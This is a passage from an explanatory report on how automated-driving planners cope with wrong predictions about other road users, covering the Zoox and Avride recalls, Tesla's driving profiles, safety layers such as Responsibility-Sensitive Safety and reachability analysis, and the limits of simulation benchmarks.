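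Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had trouble with a similar trade-off. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), covers the software on 332 vehicles. Between late August and early December 2025, Zoox found 62 cases in which its vehicles had crossed a lane line unnecessarily at or near an intersection. Some then stopped in front of oncoming traffic. No collisions resulted.

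Zoox gave several causes, including mislabelled double-parked vehicles, unexpected changes of route, and badly executed attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic. Those attempts put vehicles in the way of other road users. Sun and colleagues' formula could produce the same mistake if the planner measured inconvenience only for the cross traffic.

Such manoeuvres are common among human drivers but did not meet Zoox's safety standards, according to eWeek's *Amazon's Zoox Recalls 332 US Vehicles Due to Software Glitch* (2025). A planner that learns its weights from recordings of human driving may therefore learn manoeuvres that its developer would issue a recall to correct.

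### Profiles the driver can choose

Tesla lets the person in the driver's seat choose how the car behaves. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human has to supervise it. The owner's manual, Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, defines five speed profiles:

| Profile | Definition in the manual |
|---|---|
| Sloth (the default) | Drives under the speed limit |
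| Chill | Uses slower lanes, with minimal lane changes |
| Standard | Drives at normal speed and matches the flow of traffic |
| Hurry | Drives faster, with more frequent lane changes |
| Mad Max | Drives faster than Hurry, with more frequent lane changes |

Tesla's manual did not define all of the profiles until around January 2026, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (2026). According to release notes reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*, a more assertive profile has a higher maximum speed, and the driver remains responsible for the car's speed at all times.

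These definitions cover speed and lane changes, but not how large a gap the car needs or how hard it may make other drivers brake. Sloth is not necessarily the most courteous choice, since a car driving below the speed limit can hold up the people behind it. An earlier set of Tesla profiles, Chill, Average and Assertive, affected both driving manner and whether the car obeyed traffic law. InsideEVs reported that Average and Assertive both allowed illegal rolling stops.

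A selectable driving profile gives the choice to the person who saves time when the car drives assertively, while other road users bear most of the inconvenience. It also makes the car harder for them to predict. A driver who has learned how one Tesla responds to a cut-in can't assume the next will respond the same way, because it may be set to a different profile. This uncertainty might discourage drivers from exploiting the cars, but it would also make honest mistakes more likely.

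### Avride's lane changes

The clearest official criticism of an automated car's assertiveness concerns Avride, which operates in Dallas and Austin. The company began carrying passengers in Dallas through Uber in December 2025. On 6 May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride's driving software, then on about 200 vehicles. The opening document, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), lists 16 crashes, all with an operator in the driver's seat, and one alleged minor injury.

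Crash videos that NHTSA reviewed showed Avride's cars changing lanes into the path of other vehicles or directly into them, failing to slow for vehicles ahead, and hitting stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. The agency wrote that this "may indicate inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence". "Inappropriate assertiveness" fits the lane changes best, since a car that hits a stationary object has not misjudged anyone's willingness to yield.

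Avride responded that its incidents per mile had steadily declined, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. In August it recalled the software on 223 systems. Avride explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) that the software could make "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence". The car might veer or merge into the next lane without yielding to a vehicle there or leaving it enough room. This could happen so suddenly that the operator had hardly any time to intervene.

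The recall report counts 21 incidents, all reported between December 2025 and April 2026, and attributes that number to the investigation. The document that opened the investigation counts 16 separate crashes. It lists 18 report numbers, but three of them appear to be versions of one report. Neither filing explains the other five incidents.

Avride's description does not specify what "high confidence" refers to. The software may have overestimated the chance that the other driver would make room, which would be the overconfidence described in earlier sections. It may also have overestimated the chance that the lane was empty, or that its own path would stay clear of the other vehicle. The case therefore shows that the cars moved over when they should not have, but not that the software predicted other drivers' intentions incorrectly.

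Avride fixed the problem by restricting what the car may do. Updates released between January and March 2026, before the investigation opened, limited the car's sideways moves and the lanes it could enter, and blocked lane changes when the software identified a possible conflict. The last of these updates reached the whole fleet on 27 April. A further update, still rolling out in August, warns the operator of a possible collision during a sideways move.

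Avride says that the first updates resolved the problem. The incidents it reported run into April, while the updates were still reaching the fleet, and the recall report does not list which software version each car was running or how often the cars now miss lane changes they could have made safely. The software can block a conflicting lane change only if it detects the conflict. If the original error was high confidence that no conflict existed, the check needs evidence independent of that estimate.

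## Safety limits that hold when the guess is wrong

Avride's block on conflicting lane changes is a safety layer, a check or limit that can override the planner's chosen move. People need this protection most when the planner is wrong about another driver, but a safety layer that relies on the same guess could fail at the same time. Some safety layers ignore the guess and use fixed assumptions about how cars brake. Others calculate everywhere the other car could physically go. A third kind starts from a prediction and widens it once the driver does something unexpected.

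### A minimum following distance

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed fixed rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The rules are based on the legal duty to take reasonable care. RSS aims to ensure that the car never causes a crash. The car could still be in one, because with traffic on every side it may have no way to avoid a driver who swerves into it.

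The rule for following another car needs the two cars' speeds and four assumed numbers. It gives the smallest safe gap (or zero, if the result is negative):

minimum gap = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / (2*b*) − *u*² / (2*B*)

Here *v* is the automated car's speed and *u* is the speed of the car ahead. The response time *ρ* is how long the automated car takes to start braking, and *a* is its maximum possible acceleration during that time. The rule assumes that the automated car can always brake at *b* or harder and the car ahead never brakes harder than *B*.

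The first two terms are the distance the automated car covers before it brakes. The third is its braking distance, and the last is that of the car ahead. Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, and the automated car might accelerate at up to 3 m/s² before braking at 4 m/s² or harder. If the car ahead brakes at up to 8 m/s², the minimum gap is 7.5 + 0.4 + 34.0 − 14.1 = 27.8 metres. The desired gap for Kesting and colleagues' normal driver is only 24.5 metres at that speed.

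When the gap falls below the minimum, the car has to start braking within the response time, at 4 m/s² or more, and continue until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. This provably prevents a collision, because the gap has to fall below the minimum before the car can hit the one ahead, and the formula leaves enough room to stop from that moment. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves the same result with a computer theorem prover. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes how to build the rule into a car. The planner drives until the gap falls below the minimum, then a simpler controller takes over and returns control once the gap is safe by some margin.

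The formula does not use the planner's beliefs about the other driver, so an overconfident belief cannot shorten the required gap. But the rule also can't take advantage of a correct belief. In the highway merge, with both cars at 20 m/s, the same settings require 43 metres between the automated car and the human driver behind it. The actual gap is 10 metres, so the rule would block an immediate merge even if the driver was certain to make room.

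### When the assumed limits are wrong

The automated car can't know how hard the car ahead can brake, so someone has to choose *B*. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a higher value covers more real cars but makes the automated car more defensive. With no limit, the formula treats the car ahead as if it had already stopped, and the gap in the example grows from 28 to 42 metres. They want regulators to set reasonable values.

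Road conditions make a safe following distance harder to set. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) calculates that two cars travelling at 25 m/s need a gap of about 40 metres when both have good grip, but about 700 metres when the automated car is on ice and the car ahead is not. The paper suggests dividing driving conditions into small categories, such as flat dry roads and icy hills, and proving the following-distance rule safe within each. The main uncertainty is then whether the car has picked the right category.

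Koopman and colleagues also found a case where the original formula gives too short a gap. Suppose the automated car can brake at 8 m/s² and is following a truck that can brake at only 4 m/s², with everything else as before. The formula gives a minimum gap of zero because the car needs less distance to stop than the truck. But the car would hit the truck while both were still moving unless it started at least 2.4 metres back. They add a term to cover this case.

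Some events break the assumptions. The car ahead may hit a fallen boulder and stop faster than any brakes could stop it, or swerve and reveal a much slower car. Another driver may cut in too close. When drivers cut in ahead of the Waymo car in Alhuraish and colleagues' recordings, the median gap was 7.6 metres, but the RSS settings above require about 18 metres at the median speeds. A car that followed the rule would brake at 4 m/s² for a fairly ordinary cut-in, even though the other car was pulling away.

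Some newer methods respond more gradually. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tests whether a car could have avoided a simulated conflict, mainly by reference to a driver model tied to a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, with RSS only as a cross-check. The driver model brakes by degrees instead of switching between safe and unsafe, based on whether the car could stop if the other vehicle braked hard and how close a collision is.

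*SafeCast* (2025), a traffic forecasting method, estimates each vehicle's braking and acceleration limits from its recent movements instead of using fixed values. This makes the forecasts less cautious, but using these estimates to set a following distance would be risky, because a driver who has braked only gently so far may still be able to brake hard. If the software lowered *B* from 8 to 4 m/s² for such a driver, the minimum gap would fall from 28 to 14 metres. If the driver then braked at 8 m/s², an automated car following at that gap would be 14 metres too close.

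### Keeping an escape open

Reachability analysis covers everything the other car could physically do, given the cars' positions and speeds and the limits on their acceleration and steering. In the forward version, the software calculates every place the other car could be at each future moment, and the planner keeps the automated car out of that region.

In dense traffic, the region that other cars could reach quickly fills the road. In the freezing robot example, cars move at 10 m/s with 12 metres between bumpers. If each car can brake at 8 m/s² and accelerate at 3 m/s², its position after one second could be anywhere within a 5.5-metre range. After about 1.5 seconds, the car behind a gap could have reached the furthest-back position possible for the car in front, so no part of the lane is certain to be empty, and a planner that has to avoid the whole region can never merge.

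*On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* (Leung, Schmerling and colleagues, 2020) explains that forward reachability is too cautious because it ignores the automated car's ability to react later, for example by swerving if the other driver swerves. The paper instead uses backward reachability, which starts from a collision and works back to find every situation in which the worst possible driver could force a crash whatever the automated car did. The car has an escape as long as it stays out of those situations. The RSS gap is a simple version of the same idea for one lane.

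The calculation is slow but can be done in advance. Leung and colleagues described the two cars with seven numbers, including their relative position and their speeds, and solved the problem on a grid of about 10 million points. This took around 70 hours on a desktop processor, but the car can look up the stored answer almost instantly. While driving, the car follows the planner's path until it gets close to an unsafe situation. It then picks the steering and braking that stay closest to that path while still leaving it a way to avoid a collision.

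Leung and colleagues tested their controller on a full-size car that had to swap lanes with a car beside it at about 8 m/s. For safety, the other car was virtual, and a person steered it with a joystick, sometimes carelessly into the automated car's path. A controller that only followed the plan did not react to the intrusion. One that switched to the strongest possible evasive manoeuvre swerved far out of its lane. Leung and colleagues' controller was almost as safe as the evasive one and almost as smooth as the one that only followed the plan.

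However, the theoretical guarantee did not fully hold. Every controller spent some time in situations that the analysis classed as unsafe, which the researchers attribute to differences between the real car and their model of it. In some faster trials, their controller also steered the car completely out of its lane, so they added a safety limit for a roadside wall. They calculated how to avoid the wall separately from how to avoid the other car, so a manoeuvre that avoids one may hit the other.

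Backward reachability can also be too cautious. In one test that began inside the unsafe region, the automated car swerved away from a car that was staying in its lane. The region is wide when two cars travel side by side at similar speeds, as they often do on highways, because the other driver could turn in at any moment.

*DualShield* (2026) also calculates the backward set in advance and reuses it in different traffic scenes. Excluding actions the other driver is unlikely to take is another way to shrink the region. *SanDRA* (2025), in which a large language model chooses manoeuvres, considers only behaviour that fits its assumed traffic rules. It also keeps ready a backup plan that brings the car to a state where it can stay safe indefinitely. Its guarantee does not cover a driver who breaks those rules.

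*Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) instead learns each driver's range of accelerations during the encounter. The software starts with an assumed range and enlarges it whenever the driver goes outside it. The car plans an efficient path together with a backup path that avoids everywhere the driver could reach with accelerations in the current range. In simulations and tests with physical vehicles, this made driving more efficient and comfortable while keeping it safe. *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (2025) similarly bases the region to avoid on how much the observed behaviour varies, and produces smaller regions than worst-case methods do.

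Yang and colleagues note that their method can cover the worst case if the starting range includes it. But the range never shrinks, so a car that includes the worst case from the start never becomes less cautious. If the car starts with a smaller range, the first unusually hard braking can fall outside that range.

### Lowering trust after a surprise

Confidence-aware prediction can narrow or widen the predicted region. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) have the software estimate how reliable its model of a person is from how well the model explains that person's recent moves. The rationality parameter *β* measures that confidence instead of a trait of the person. When *β* is low, the model predicts nearly random moves, so the region spreads in every direction.

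The software keeps a probability for each of about ten values of *β* and updates them with Bayes' rule after each observed action.

Suppose the model of the driver in the merge gives yielding a reward one unit higher than keeping going. The software considers only *β* = 5 and *β* = 0.1, and assigns a 90% probability to *β* = 5. A driver keeps going with probability 0.7% if *β* is 5 and 47.5% if it is 0.1. If the driver keeps going, the probability that *β* is 5 drops to 11%, and the predicted chance that the driver will yield at the next step drops from 95% to 58%.

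A long run of accurate predictions would make the software slower to revise its probabilities. If it had assigned a probability of 99.99% to the higher value, it would take three such surprises to bring that probability below half. Fisac and colleagues reduce this problem by shifting the probabilities back towards equality after each observation, so older evidence counts for less.

They recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated a small quadcopter flying through the same space. The quadcopter rejected any path with a collision probability above 1% at any moment. They compared the adaptive method with two versions whose confidence was fixed, one high and one low. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three kept similar distances from them. When people walked around a coffee spill that the software did not know about, the adaptive quadcopter kept further away from them than the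 others did and still arrived sooner. When people headed for an unknown goal, it kept about the same distance as the others but arrived several seconds sooner.

The walks were recorded, so nobody could react to the quadcopter, and the method assumes that people don't react. It also rates a whole path's risk by its most dangerous moment, which Fisac and colleagues acknowledge underestimates the total risk. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) is about making such predictions faster.

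*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) adapts the idea to drivers who do react. Its safety layer estimates whether the driver is acting as a leader or a follower, and how much confidence to place in the leader-follower model itself. It discards very unlikely responses, then uses the strongest braking, acceleration and turning among the rest as the driver's limits in a backward reachability calculation. When confidence is low, hardly any response is unlikely enough to discard, so the layer returns to guarding against nearly everything the driver could physically do.

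They simulated 20 encounters with each of three kinds of driver, in a roundabout and on a highway. The table shows how often the safety layer overrode the planner.

| Simulated driver | Roundabout, full set | Roundabout, adjusted set | Highway, full set | Highway, adjusted set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the model | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Follows it imperfectly | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
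| Ignores the automated car | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

The adjusted layer intervened much less than the full layer with drivers who followed the model, and about as often with drivers who ignored the car. There were no collisions in 20 runs, but that is compatible with a true collision rate as high as 14%. More convincing evidence came from removing the confidence estimate, which made the safety layer rely on the model completely. The car then collided with the driver who ignored it in 25% of roundabout encounters.

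Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 recorded encounters between human drivers. The adjusted layer flagged fewer of them as unsafe than the full layer did, but it still flagged some ordinary driving.

The main weakness of the approach is that confidence falls only after the driver does something unexpected. The simulated driver who ignored the car did so from the start, which gave the software time to notice. A driver who makes room for two seconds and then accelerates is harder to handle. While confidence is high, the smaller region lets the car enter situations it can escape only if the driver behaves as predicted. If the driver does something else, the region expands again, but the car may already be inside it with no certain way out.

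Wang and colleagues' adaptive margin, described earlier, responds less to surprises. It grows with the variance of the driver estimate, which the software calculates mainly from how informative each observation should be, not from whether the driver's behaviour matched the forecast. Very unexpected behaviour can therefore leave the margin almost unchanged. Their performance proof assumes that the variance correctly reflects how wrong the estimate is likely to be.

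### When the planner and the safety layer share a mistake

Suppose a planner misjudges one merge in 1,000, and an independent safety layer catches 99% of its mistakes. One merge in 100,000 then goes wrong. If the safety layer instead relies on the planner's forecast, it may catch almost none of these mistakes, leaving the rate close to one in 1,000.

Tian and colleagues criticise an earlier safety layer because it narrowed the other driver's possible actions using forecasts learned from data, and could not detect when those forecasts had become unreliable. In their own tests, the planner always assumed that the driver would follow, while the safety layer also allowed for a driver who might lead or might not fit the model at all. The safety layer could therefore correct a mistake that the planner could not detect.

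*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) measured how much harm a shared estimate can cause. In its simulation, a car meets someone crossing the road who may be a pedestrian or a much faster Segway rider. The safety layer ignores any type whose probability has fallen below a threshold and guards against what the remaining types could do. The simulated person is an adversary trained to cause a collision, and it learned to move in ways that keep the car unsure.

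In 475 of 20,000 trials, the person did something outside the range the software treated as possible. The car collided or left the road in 338 of those trials (71%), compared with 100 of the other 19,525 (about 0.5%). The safety layer was therefore of little use when the software's estimate of that range was wrong.

In this simulation, the car was less safe and finished its task less often when its safety layer ignored the estimate. In an earlier set of 1,000 trials, a layer that considered only physical positions and speeds kept the car safe 77.7% of the time and let it finish its task in 37.6% of trials. With the layer that used the estimate, those figures were 94.3% and 99.8%. Both layers were neural networks that approximate a reachability calculation too large to solve exactly, so the layer that ignored the estimate did not have the guarantee that an exact calculation would give.

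Hu's remedy is to use the estimate only where it is likely to be reliable. A separate classifier predicts from the start of each encounter whether the person's actions will stay within the expected range. If it predicts that they won't, the car switches to a more conservative safety layer, where one is available, or hands control back to a human driver. The classifier rejected about 5% of starting situations. In 20,000 new trials that began in the accepted ones, unsafe outcomes fell from 438 to 107.

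The estimate had been wrong in 101 of those 107 cases, so the classifier missed some of the situations it was supposed to catch. It also learned from simulations of the same adversary that Hu used in the test. His statistical guarantee applies to encounters like those in the simulation, but a real person may behave differently.

Even a rule that ignores predictions can share the planner's errors, because it depends on the detected positions of other vehicles. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at least two independent sensing systems to be able to detect each object. Without this redundancy, an RSS check that uses the planner's list of vehicles will allow a lane change into a car missing from the list.

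## What simulation tests show about wrong guesses

Most evidence about how planners cope with wrong guesses comes from software tests, because nobody can safely stage thousands of bad merges on public roads. Researchers can compare a planner's output with a recording, let the planner drive among vehicles that replay their recorded paths, or let it drive among simulated drivers that respond to it. The same planner can perform well in one of these tests and poorly in another.

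### Scoring against a recording

In the simplest test, the software receives the first few seconds of a recorded scene and produces a forecast or a plan. The score is the distance between that output and what happened next. Qiu and colleagues, for example, report that their planner's paths are on average 0.55 metres from the recorded ones.

This test takes little computing, but the planner's choices don't affect what happens next. If the recorded driver in the merge moved over, a plan to wait scores badly even if waiting would have been just as good. Small errors also can't build up, because the software never has to continue from its own mistakes.

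*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) shows that such scores can be misleading. It reports results for two planners retrained on several sets of dangerous scenes. One set gave the planner DiffusionDrive its best results when the test only compared plans with reference paths. But when DiffusionDrive had to drive after that training, it collided in 38.8% of tests, up from 37.5% before. Training on scenes aimed at the planner's own weaknesses cut the collision rate to 19.2%.

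Accurate forecasts still matter. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), which uses "probing" to mean reading a network's internal values, reports that correcting a network's wrong forecasts often improved its plans. Before near-collisions, the networks' attention shifted to the critical vehicle too late. A score averaged over every vehicle in view can hide this, because most of those vehicles don't affect what the car should do.

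### Driving among replayed cars

Suppose that in a recording, a car on the ramp merged behind a through-lane driver who held a steady 20 metres per second. In the test, the automated car takes the ramp car's place but merges 10 metres ahead of the through-lane car, at 19 metres per second. The replayed through-lane car keeps to its recorded speed and hits the automated car ten seconds later. The test counts this as a collision, although a real driver could have avoided it by slowing down by just one metre per second.

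Replay can also make a planner look better than it is, as in the earlier merging tests on US and German recordings, because a driver who made room in the recording always makes room again.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, measured how much this matters by running four planners through the same episodes twice. In one version, the other vehicles replayed their paths. In the other, they followed the same paths but used the IDM to brake for anything in the way.

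| Collisions in 656 paired episodes | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Automated car at fault | 113 | 139 |
| Automated car not at fault | 195 | 9 |

Nearly all the collisions in the bottom row of the replay test were rear-end, and few followed hard braking by the automated car. According to the paper's abstract, replay undercounts collisions the automated car causes. However, the rise from 113 to 139 could be due to chance.

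The fall from 195 to 9 results partly from the simulation's design, because IDM drivers always brake for the car ahead. It shows that most of these collisions disappear if every driver behind is attentive. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether their reactive traffic matches real driving. *Apollo World* (2026) also reports that reactive drivers removed 87% of replay collisions in ordinary scenes and 94% in safety-critical ones.

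Simulation tests still use replay partly because it takes little computation. *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) generates the other vehicles' paths in advance for its collision tests and replays the same paths for every planner. It simulates other drivers live only where their response is essential, such as when the automated car honks.

A replayed car is also a fair stand-in for a driver who is looking at a phone, because it doesn't react to other cars. This may be one reason why mixing replayed and reactive traffic works well in training. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) found that training among reactive vehicles reduced collisions in the first second of driving by more than 23% compared with training among replayed ones. Over the full six seconds, an even mix of the two gave the most robust results.

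### Simulated drivers who give way too easily

Simulated drivers that react to the automated car can make its merges look safer than they are. When the car cuts in much too close, a driver simulated with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) brakes harder than a real car could, and the simulator records a successful merge.

Developers who tune a planner only among such drivers will conclude that cutting in is the best policy. In the earlier leader-follower example, however, one unresponsive driver in twenty was enough to make waiting better.

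A planner may need little information about people to score well on nuPlan, a benchmark based on 1,282 hours of driving in four cities. PDM, the planner that won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, assumes that every other vehicle will hold its current speed. It compares 15 ways of following its lane and cannot change lanes. According to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, it scores 92 out of 100 on the most widely used set of nuPlan scenes.

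*Driving is a Game* (2025) partly explains this. Assuming constant speed predicted nuPlan's IDM traffic over the next tenth of a second better than a network trained on human driving did. Constant speed is hard to beat over such a short time, but its advantage shrank when learned drivers replaced the IDM ones. *nuPlan-R* (2025) has since rebuilt the benchmark with learned drivers that react.

Li and colleagues also replaced their traffic with a few IDM vehicles. This changed whether the automated car collided in about half the episodes. One planner's score rose from 0.44 to 0.59. The replacement traffic was both thinner and more predictable, so the test does not show how much each difference mattered.

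### When the population changes

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* runs a more direct test, which keeps the planner and 1,000 busy scenes from Waymo's recordings fixed and changes only the other drivers. A planner scores zero for a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise it scores up to 100 for comfortable driving that keeps to the lane.

The table compares PDM with a "self-play" planner, which learned by driving among copies of itself, and with a hybrid that uses PDM until PDM finds no acceptable path.

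| Other drivers | PDM | Self-play | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play drivers | 29 | 59 | 74 |
| IDM | 24 | 45 | 57 |
| Learned from human recordings | 30 | 47 | 63 |
| Replayed | 21 | 37 | 52 |
| Aggressive | 21 | 46 | 53 |
| Normal | 14 | 43 | 47 |
| Cautious | 8 | 40 | 39 |
| Mixed styles | 13 | 43 | 45 |

The self-play planner almost never caused a collision among drivers like itself. Among IDM drivers, its collision rate was about ten times as high, and training for 100 billion steps did not eliminate the difference. IDM drivers are predictable and cooperative, so the planner had trouble because their behaviour was unfamiliar, not because it was aggressive.

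Cautious drivers produced the lowest scores for PDM and the hybrid. PDM mostly failed to reach its goal among them, because yielding drivers blocked its way and it could not negotiate a way past. A planner trained to imitate human recordings instead collided more often among cautious drivers and IDM drivers, apparently because it misjudged how they yield. A single score that combines safety with progress can't distinguish these failures. The simulator also has no traffic lights or stop signs, so it lacks some of the cues that settle real encounters.

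Other tests report collisions separately, but the rates are hard to interpret without a description of the other drivers. On a set of dense scenes, *Apollo World* reports collision rates of 2.1% with its most conservative drivers, 3.8% with its default ones and 15.6% with its most aggressive. In *Scenario Dreamer* (2025), a simple IDM planner collided in 4.9% of tests among simulated drivers adjusted to behave well. Adjusting them to be adversarial raised the rate by 7 percentage points.

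### Whether keeping a belief helps

These benchmarks don't show whether planners that keep a belief over several driver types cope better than planners that commit to one. None of the planners in the table above keeps an explicit belief about driving style. Pfaffmann and colleagues use an explicit belief about where pedestrians are heading, but they drew their training and test scenes from the same nine scenarios.

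The closest evidence still comes from Sunberg and Kochenderfer's simulated freeway. Planning with the full belief worked better there than planning with a single estimate, but performance fell considerably when the drivers' actual settings varied more than the planner assumed. More recent tests of contingency planning and probing also support keeping several possibilities open, but the simulated people in those tests nearly always behaved like one of the types the planner considered. When Hu's simulated road user behaved outside the expected range, the car usually crashed or left the road.

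A belief about a driver's type therefore seems to help when the car can't tell which of its listed types the driver fits, but there is little evidence that it helps when the driver fits none of them.

A confident wrong belief can be as bad as committing to one type. *Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties* (2025) simulates a car in the through lane when a merging driver's preferred speed is unknown. If the car assigns equal probability to a faster and a slower type of driver, it holds its speed of about 3 metres per second. At 90% probability for the faster type, it slows to let the driver merge ahead, and at 90% for the slower type, it speeds up so that the driver merges behind. If it speeds up but the driver is actually the faster type, both vehicles may accelerate towards the same space.

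Forecasting networks trained on ordinary driving assign too little probability to rare events, such as someone running a red light. To plan for such events, Zhao and Soatto (2025), in *Robust Planning for Autonomous Driving via Mixed Adversarial Diffusion Predictions*, generate a second set of forecasts steered towards collisions with the plan under consideration. The planner averages costs over both sets, with a fixed weight on the adversarial one.

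Suppose the forecast gives a 99.9% chance that the driver in the merge will yield, and the adversarial set, in which the driver always keeps going, has a weight of 10%. With the earlier costs, the expected cost is about 10 for merging at once, 5 for waiting and about 1.5 for edging over. The car therefore edges over, whereas it would have merged at once based on the forecast alone. The fixed weight limits the influence of an overconfident forecast, but it also makes the car needlessly cautious with drivers it has judged correctly. Zhao and Soatto tested the method with simulated jaywalkers and a driver running a red light, and report that it was robust without becoming overly cautious.

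Researchers could measure overconfidence directly by comparing the collision risk a planner predicts with how often it collides. According to *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026), nobody had done this systematically for planners while they were driving. The studies it cites often found fewer collisions than the planner's limit allowed, which suggests the planners were too cautious in those tests.

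### How researchers build and check simulated drivers

Simulated drivers range from formulas such as the IDM to neural networks trained on recorded driving. Researchers have also tried general-purpose language models. *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (2026) tests OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 110 simplified merges each.

A common check on simulated traffic is a realism score, which compares the vehicles' speeds, distances and road positions with those in recordings. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, the recordings score 0.80, the network trained on them 0.74 and the IDM 0.67. Drivers with nearly the same score can still affect a planner's result very differently. The aggressive, normal and cautious drivers all score 0.68 or 0.69, but PDM's result falls from 21 among the aggressive ones to 8 among the cautious ones.

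Realism benchmarks can also miss whether simulated drivers respond properly to an automated car. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) points out that these benchmarks usually control all the vehicles together and reward similarity to recorded traffic. It instead makes the automated car depart from the recording and checks how the others respond. The recording can't supply the correct response in that case, because it shows only how people responded to what the car originally did.

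### Waymo's virtual driver

In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced ReD, short for Reference Driver, a model of how a careful and competent person avoids a crash. Waymo uses it mainly as a benchmark to assess how well its own software avoids collisions. ReD extends an earlier model, NIEON, which represents an unimpaired driver with eyes on the conflict and mainly models when that driver would react. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026) uses NIEON to assess Waymo's software in reconstructed fatal collisions.

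*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes the research behind ReD. Active inference is a neuroscience theory that people act to keep what they observe close to what they expect and prefer. In the model, the driver's expected outcomes are staying in lane, continuing to move and not crashing. The model predicts many possible paths for the other vehicle and gives more weight to those that follow the rules, until that vehicle starts to break them. Surprise builds up as the current plan looks worse, and the model makes a new plan only when the total crosses a threshold.

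In one simulation, the car ahead brakes hard. The model driver needs 0.6 seconds to perceive the change, another 0.6 for enough surprise to build up, and 0.2 to move a foot to the brake, a total of 1.4 seconds. The researchers compared the model with people in three situations:

| Situation | Human evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes hard | A meta-analysis of braking times, and braking strength in US and African driving data | Close match for both |
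| Oncoming car enters the lane | 21 or 22 drivers per version in a Leeds simulator | Similar outcomes, but the model steers at least half a second late in one version |
| Car turns into the lane without yielding | 26 drivers per version in a simulator in Guelph, Canada | Typical reaction times mostly within 0.2 seconds |

The researchers tuned the model by hand to fit the first two situations, so the third tests whether it generalises. With the same settings there, the model also collided often in the version where most people collided.

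Wrong guesses help explain those collisions. When the researchers removed the model's assumption that others follow the rules, it reacted sooner and avoided nearly every crash at the intersection. When they removed its uncertainty about the other car's path, it avoided every crash, both at the intersection and with the oncoming car. But the oncoming car always continued across in these tests, and testing only one behavior can make overconfidence look safer than it is. If the car had turned back, an early swerve could have caused a collision.

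The model has limits as a stand-in for people in a merge. Its tests have included only one other vehicle at a time, and that vehicle never reacts. The model also uses one set of preferences for everyone, so its reaction times vary less than people's. It reproduces human failures too, which limits its use as a benchmark. In the hardest version of the oncoming-car test, the model crashed in 82% of runs, so an automated car could match it there and still usually crash.

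### Results with people and results with software

People have taken part in relatively few of the experiments on wrong guesses, and mostly in small numbers.

| Finding | Who the other drivers were |
|---|---|
| A car can make drivers slow down or go first | 10 people in a simulator |
| A nudge helps to tell attentive drivers from distracted ones | 8 people in a simulator |
| Drivers learn to resist a car that keeps influencing them | 45 people online and 10 with a steering wheel |
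| Drivers accept smaller gaps in front of a car that looks automated | 18 people on a quiet road |
| Planning with a full belief beats planning with one estimate | Software |
| Planners do worse among unfamiliar drivers | Software |
| Reactive traffic removes most replay collisions | Software |

The experiments with people show how drivers respond to an automated car's moves, but none tests whether a planner tuned to one group of drivers is still safe around another. An operator needs to know this before entering a new city.

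Small studies can easily miss a type of driver that the planner has left out. If 5% of drivers are of that type, a study of ten people has a 60% chance of including none of them. A study would need about 59 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

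## Crashes and recalls that followed wrong predictions

Operators test their prediction software on far more people on public roads than any simulator study includes, but they publish few of the results. Outsiders mostly learn about a wrong prediction when it ends in a crash or a recall. In the United States, a company that decides its cars have a safety defect has to describe it to NHTSA in a Part 573 report, even if a software update has already fixed every car. Several of these reports describe a wrong prediction about another vehicle.

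In some real crashes, the software expected the road ahead to be clear. In others, it expected another vehicle to get in the way, and the car's attempt to avoid that vehicle led to the crash. These crashes are harder to sort into two kinds than the mistakes in the merge.

### When the software expected a clear path

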